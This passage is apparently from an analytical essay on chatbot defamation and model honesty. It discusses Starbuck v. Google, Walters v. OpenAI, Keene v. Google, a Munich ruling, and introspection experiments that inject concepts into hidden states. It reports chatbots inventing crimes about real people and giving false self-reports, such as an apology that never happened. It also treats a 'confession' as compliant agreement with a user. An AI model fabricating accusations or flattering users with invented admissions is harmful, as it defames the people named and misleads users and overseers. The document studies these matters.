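Knowing the contrary fact doesn't make a false statement a lie, because people also misstate things they know. It is a lie if the falsehood serves a goal. If the model writes "convicted" when working for the rival's campaign and "acquitted" for everyone else, the pattern suggests a purpose, though it may be the prompt writer's purpose rather than the model's. If the model occasionally writes "convicted" for no apparent reason, a slip is the better explanation, and asking it directly about the verdict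 before it publishes the biography may be enough to catch the error.

A signal counts as a warning only if it can change what the model does. Researchers have to show that it leads to refusals at its normal strength, which the best-known features for unfamiliar names largely failed to do. Without that evidence, the signal belongs in the row below. Letting a model abstain can also suppress correct answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had that option, it abstained on 94 percent of its persistent errors, but also on 62 percent of the questions it had answered correctly.

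A signal that doesn't affect anything the model does is like an unopened court file in a newsroom. The file doesn't make the reporter a liar, but an editor who had it and never looked could reasonably be called careless. Similarly, a developer who can read the signal and ignores it may be at fault even if the model isn't.

If there is no signal, the correction has to come from outside the model. Of the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice, asking again through the fifth turn corrected 2, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Retrieved text worked better, but only if it contained the answer. Across four models, a sentence with the right answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of such errors. A sentence without it corrected 2 to 12 percent and led the models to change 22 to 70 percent of their right answers. For Quillfeather, a report of the verdict would probably help, while an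 article that only describes the charges could make things worse.

Several of these verdicts depend on which theory of belief one accepts. Hicks and his colleagues would call the false sentence bullshit in every row. The hardest case for their view is the model that gives the true answer to everyone except the rival's campaign, because its answers depend on the fact it withholds from that campaign.

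People who think models have beliefs can also disagree about what a particular model believes. Suppose a model answers "convicted" to every neutral question about Quillfeather, while a probe of its hidden states ranks "acquitted" first, as in the research on hidden knowledge. By MASK's definition, the model believes that the court convicted her, so its accusation is inaccurate but honest. Herrmann and Levinstein would first ask whether the model uses the probed signal for anything. If the signal met all four of their conditions, then on their account the model would believe she was acquitted and contradict that belief every time someone asked. Now suppose a model always answers "acquitted" to direct questions but has no internal signal that researchers can find. It would have a belief by MASK's definition, but Herrmann and Levinstein would have no signal to test against their conditions,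 though they accept that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

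## Courts and the question of what the system knew

US defamation law also distinguishes lies from carelessness and honest mistakes, but based on what people knew, not what a language model represented. A public figure who sues over a false statement has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It doesn't mean spite. The US Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* in 1964. According to Techdirt's *actual malice* archive, the Court declined to hear an appeal seeking to overturn it in mid-2026. A private citizen like Edwin Tarrowby would usually have to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

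When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, applied this rule to a chatbot's accusations and noted that she had few earlier cases to guide her. At a newspaper, the responsible people are reporters and editors, but it is much less clear who is responsible for a chatbot's sentence that nobody at the company wrote or read.

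Lawyers in such a case might look for evidence in the model's hidden states, in the chatbot's explanation of why it wrote the accusation, or in letters and internal records that show what employees knew. Only the letters and records bear directly on actual malice. The other evidence matters only if it helps show what those employees knew or intended.

### A chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he alleges that Google's chatbots invented accusations against him for two years and cited news articles that don't exist. In 2023, Bard, Google's first public chatbot, falsely described him as a supporter of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into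 its newer system, Gemini. They include false claims that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, that several women accused him of sexual assault, and that he shot a man. Google does not claim that any of the 22 statements is true.

Google said publicly that the case mostly concerned Bard hallucinations it had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the disputed statements as Bard's, but the dates in the complaint don't support that description. Google's spokesperson made the better point that a creative user can get a chatbot to write something misleading, as reported in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

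Part of Starbuck's case rests on what Gemini wrote about itself. According to the complaint, Gemini told a user in September 2025 that its falsehoods were "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disagree with politically, not a bug. The complaint says it also wrote that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. If the claim of bias were accurate, somebody at Google would have intended the falsehoods, which would be a clear case of actual malice.

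Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Starbuck wanted the court to believe what the chatbot wrote about Google while also claiming that the chatbot routinely invents things about him. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the confession.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss any part of the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Adams wrote that she could not yet rule out that the system can review its own programming, that it therefore "knows" Google engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational and made clear that she was not endorsing the allegations, but she would not disregard the theory before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

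The ruling therefore gives the confession very little support as evidence. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) repeats the judge's word "sensational" for this way of proving actual malice, which relies on a chatbot's alleged statements against its maker. Volokh had rejected the idea on the day Starbuck sued, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He wrote that a chatbot's statements about the facts and the law are neither admissions by the company nor evidence of the facts or the law. He added that the relevant knowledge is Google's, not the AI's.

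### Testing whether models can report their own states

Experiments can partly test Adams's first step, that a model might be able to examine itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude models could report on their internal states (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). A model is trained on a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it without examining anything, so the researchers put a known state into the model and checked whether its report changed.

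Researchers recorded a model's hidden states while it read a text in capital letters, and subtracted its hidden states for a control text. The difference represents something like "all caps". They then told the model that they might inject a thought into its processing, added the difference to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

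At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The researchers conclude that models have some awareness of their own states but that this awareness is highly unreliable. Even in successful trials, the researchers could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. The model may have invented its other descriptions, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

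In another experiment, researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its hidden states from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own intention depended on its internal state but was still wrong about where the word came from.

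These results support Starbuck's theory less than they might seem to. The researchers require a genuine report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to come from an internal process rather than from the model reading its own earlier text. They also require the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, which they say they have not shown directly. Gemini's confession has not been shown to meet any of these requirements. It may fail the requirement of an internal process, because a conversation about false accusations already contains what a model would need to write that it makes them.

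A confession is useful evidence only if the model would be much less likely to produce it were it untrue. In odds, where the odds of a 10 percent chance are 1 to 9,

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true / chance of the report if false)

The table applies this to the injection experiment and to a chatbot under persistent questioning. There were no false reports in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3 percent. The figures for the confession are assumptions meant to represent a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever a user suggests.

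| | Injected concept | Confession under questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the report if true | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of the report if false | below 3% | 50% |
| Ratio | about 7 or more | 1.2 |
| A 10% chance beforehand becomes | about 43% or more | about 12% |

The confession is three times as likely as the experimental report when the thing reported is true, but it is almost worthless as evidence because a compliant chatbot would often produce one even when the thing reported is false. Researchers could measure how often Gemini does this by asking it the same questions about other people. If it also produced a confession of engineered bias against Edwin Tarrowby, whom nobody at Google has heard of, its confession about Starbuck would not be evidence of bias against him. The complaint quotes Gemini's answer but not the prompt, so the prompt's exact wording would have to come from discovery.

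### Why the subject of the confession matters

Even a model with excellent introspection would have trouble with this question. An injected concept is present in the hidden states while the model answers, but the motives of Google's executives are facts about people, and a model can represent them only if it learned about them in training or if they appear in its current text. If Google had put an instruction to disparage Starbuck in Gemini's system prompt, Gemini might be able to repeat it. But then the instruction itself would be the evidence, and Starbuck's lawyers could demand it directly from Google.

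A model may have better access to its own tendencies than to their causes. The Anthropic researchers cite earlier work in which models identified tendencies they had acquired in training. Gemini's statement that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck could therefore have been right, and the list of false statements suggests that it was. The claim that Google engineered this tendency goes much further, because the same behaviour could come from a strong association in the training text (an associated hallucination) or from users' questions that assume an accusation exists. Similar caution applies to the number of users, since a language model has no information about how many people have read its answers unless someone gives it access to those records.

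*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* contains some of the best evidence against relying on chatbots' admissions that they made false claims. When Starbuck asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him, it wrote that it had, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised. Starbuck's own lawyers call the apology untrue. In August 2025, Google's chatbot Gemma retracted its claims of sexual abuse and wrote that it had fabricated them, but then wrote that the women it had invented had really complained of workplace mistreatment. A chatbot generates a retraction by the same process as the accusation, and the retraction can contain new inventions.

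The complaint also includes a comparison that doesn't depend on self-reports. Starbuck alleges that Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused a similar request about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat. One pair of prompts is weak evidence because small changes in wording can determine whether a chatbot refuses. Repeating the test with hundreds of matched names from both parties could show whether the system treats people differently according to their politics. A consistent difference would be far stronger evidence of bias than a self-report of bias, although it wouldn't show that anyone intended it.

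### What a probe could add

If discovery gave Starbuck's experts access to the model versions that generated the 22 statements, they could start by replacing his name with an invented one, or by blocking attention to it, as Cheang and colleagues did. If the accusations hardly changed, the questions probably produced them, which would be evidence against a bias aimed at Starbuck. If the accusations disappeared, they depended on something the model had learned about his name. That could come from deliberate bias, or equally from years of news coverage that put his name near words like "accused" and "controversy".

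The experts could narrow this down by comparing the model before and after Google trained it as an assistant. If only the later version linked Starbuck with crimes, the link would have come from training in which Google's employees chose the examples and the rewards. Lawyers would then know which records to ask for. Without those records, the experts couldn't tell whether the link came from a plan to harm him or was a side effect that nobody noticed.

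A truth probe would be less relevant to the legal question. If it scored "Starbuck shot a man" as false, this would suggest that the model contained information about the claim's falsehood, but not that any employee knew it was false.

The position changes if the company runs the probe and someone reads the results. A log showing that a monitor had flagged hundreds of accusations against one man, and that engineers had decided to ignore the flags, would be evidence about what people at the company knew. Even then, a flag wouldn't prove they knew an accusation was false, because current detectors also flag many true claims. Companies also have an incentive not to monitor their models, because monitoring creates such logs. A negligence claim would partly correct for this if a court decided that a reasonable company would have monitored its model, but a public figure has to prove more than negligence.

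### Knowing that models err and knowing about one error

*Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia, was the first US case of this kind to reach a judgment on the evidence. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation. The claim was false. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that Walters was not a party to the lawsuit.

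The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after discovery. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI Tells Us About AI Hallucinations and Defamation Liability*, stresses that the court gave several independent reasons, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl testified that he didn't believe the output at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. According to Haynes Boone, Walters also had no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI was negligent, and the court credited the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and its warnings to users.

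Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and still marketed it as a research tool. The court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this output would probably be false. That seems right for a standard based on knowledge, because every developer knows its model sometimes invents things about people. If that general knowledge were enough, every false accusation by a chatbot would count as actual malice.

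A company can gain the more specific knowledge when someone complains to it. Starbuck alleges that he alerted Google on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and that his lawyers wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. Adams didn't know what the letters said, but she found it possible that they identified the same false claims, reached the people responsible and led to no correction. Volokh, who dismissed the chatbot's confession, also thought that continuing to publish after such a warning might be enough to show actual malice.

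*Can AI Defame?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a defence companies can offer: hallucinations don't result from human choice and so can't involve actual malice. The defence is persuasive for the first false answer about someone, when nobody at the company has seen it. It is weaker after a complaint, because employees then choose whether to leave the system unchanged, block answers about that person, or check accusations against sources.

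A complaint is stronger evidence that the company knew a claim was false if the model later repeats that claim, because the company has had the chance to investigate it. If the model instead invents a different crime each time, as Google's chatbots allegedly did with Starbuck, a letter about one accusation warns the company only that others about the same person are likely to be false. Neither *Walters* nor the Starbuck ruling has settled whether ignoring that warning amounts to reckless disregard.

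*Keene v. Google*, in federal court in Illinois, may give a clearer answer. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The murder claim is false. In the series, the FBI sends Keene into prison to befriend a suspected serial killer, so the system may have attributed the other man's history to Keene. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that the case could go forward.

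Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after June 27. He also alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. But he says an AI Overview again stated on June 15, 2026, that he was serving a life sentence. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Google had argued that a disclaimer warned users of mistakes, but Judge Thomas Durkin found a factual dispute over whether the disclaimer appeared.

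If Keene can prove these allegations, he will have stronger evidence of knowledge than chatbot output that reads like a confession. In Starbuck's case, Bard described an apology that Starbuck says never happened. Keene alleges that Google itself apologized, which would show that someone there had learned of the error about a year before the system repeated it.

### The German approach

A Munich court decided against Google by asking whose statement the AI had made. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" for searches on the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and users who searched with that word got an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the overview described the company as "known for dubious business practices". This was false, and the law firm's warning notice that the overview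 cited was about a different company (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026).

The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google in case 26 O 869/26. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court held Google directly responsible because the AI overview was Google's own content, not a list of search results. The AI had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, so Google couldn't attribute them to anyone else. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and Google had not responded adequately. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

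The model's internal state matters much less under this approach. German law allows a court to order someone to stop spreading a false statement without proof that they knew it was false, whereas a US public figure seeking damages has to prove what people at the company knew. For the publishers, it was enough that the statement was false and that it was Google's. A probe might help engineers find out why the system confused two companies, but the court didn't need to know why to order Google to remove the claim.
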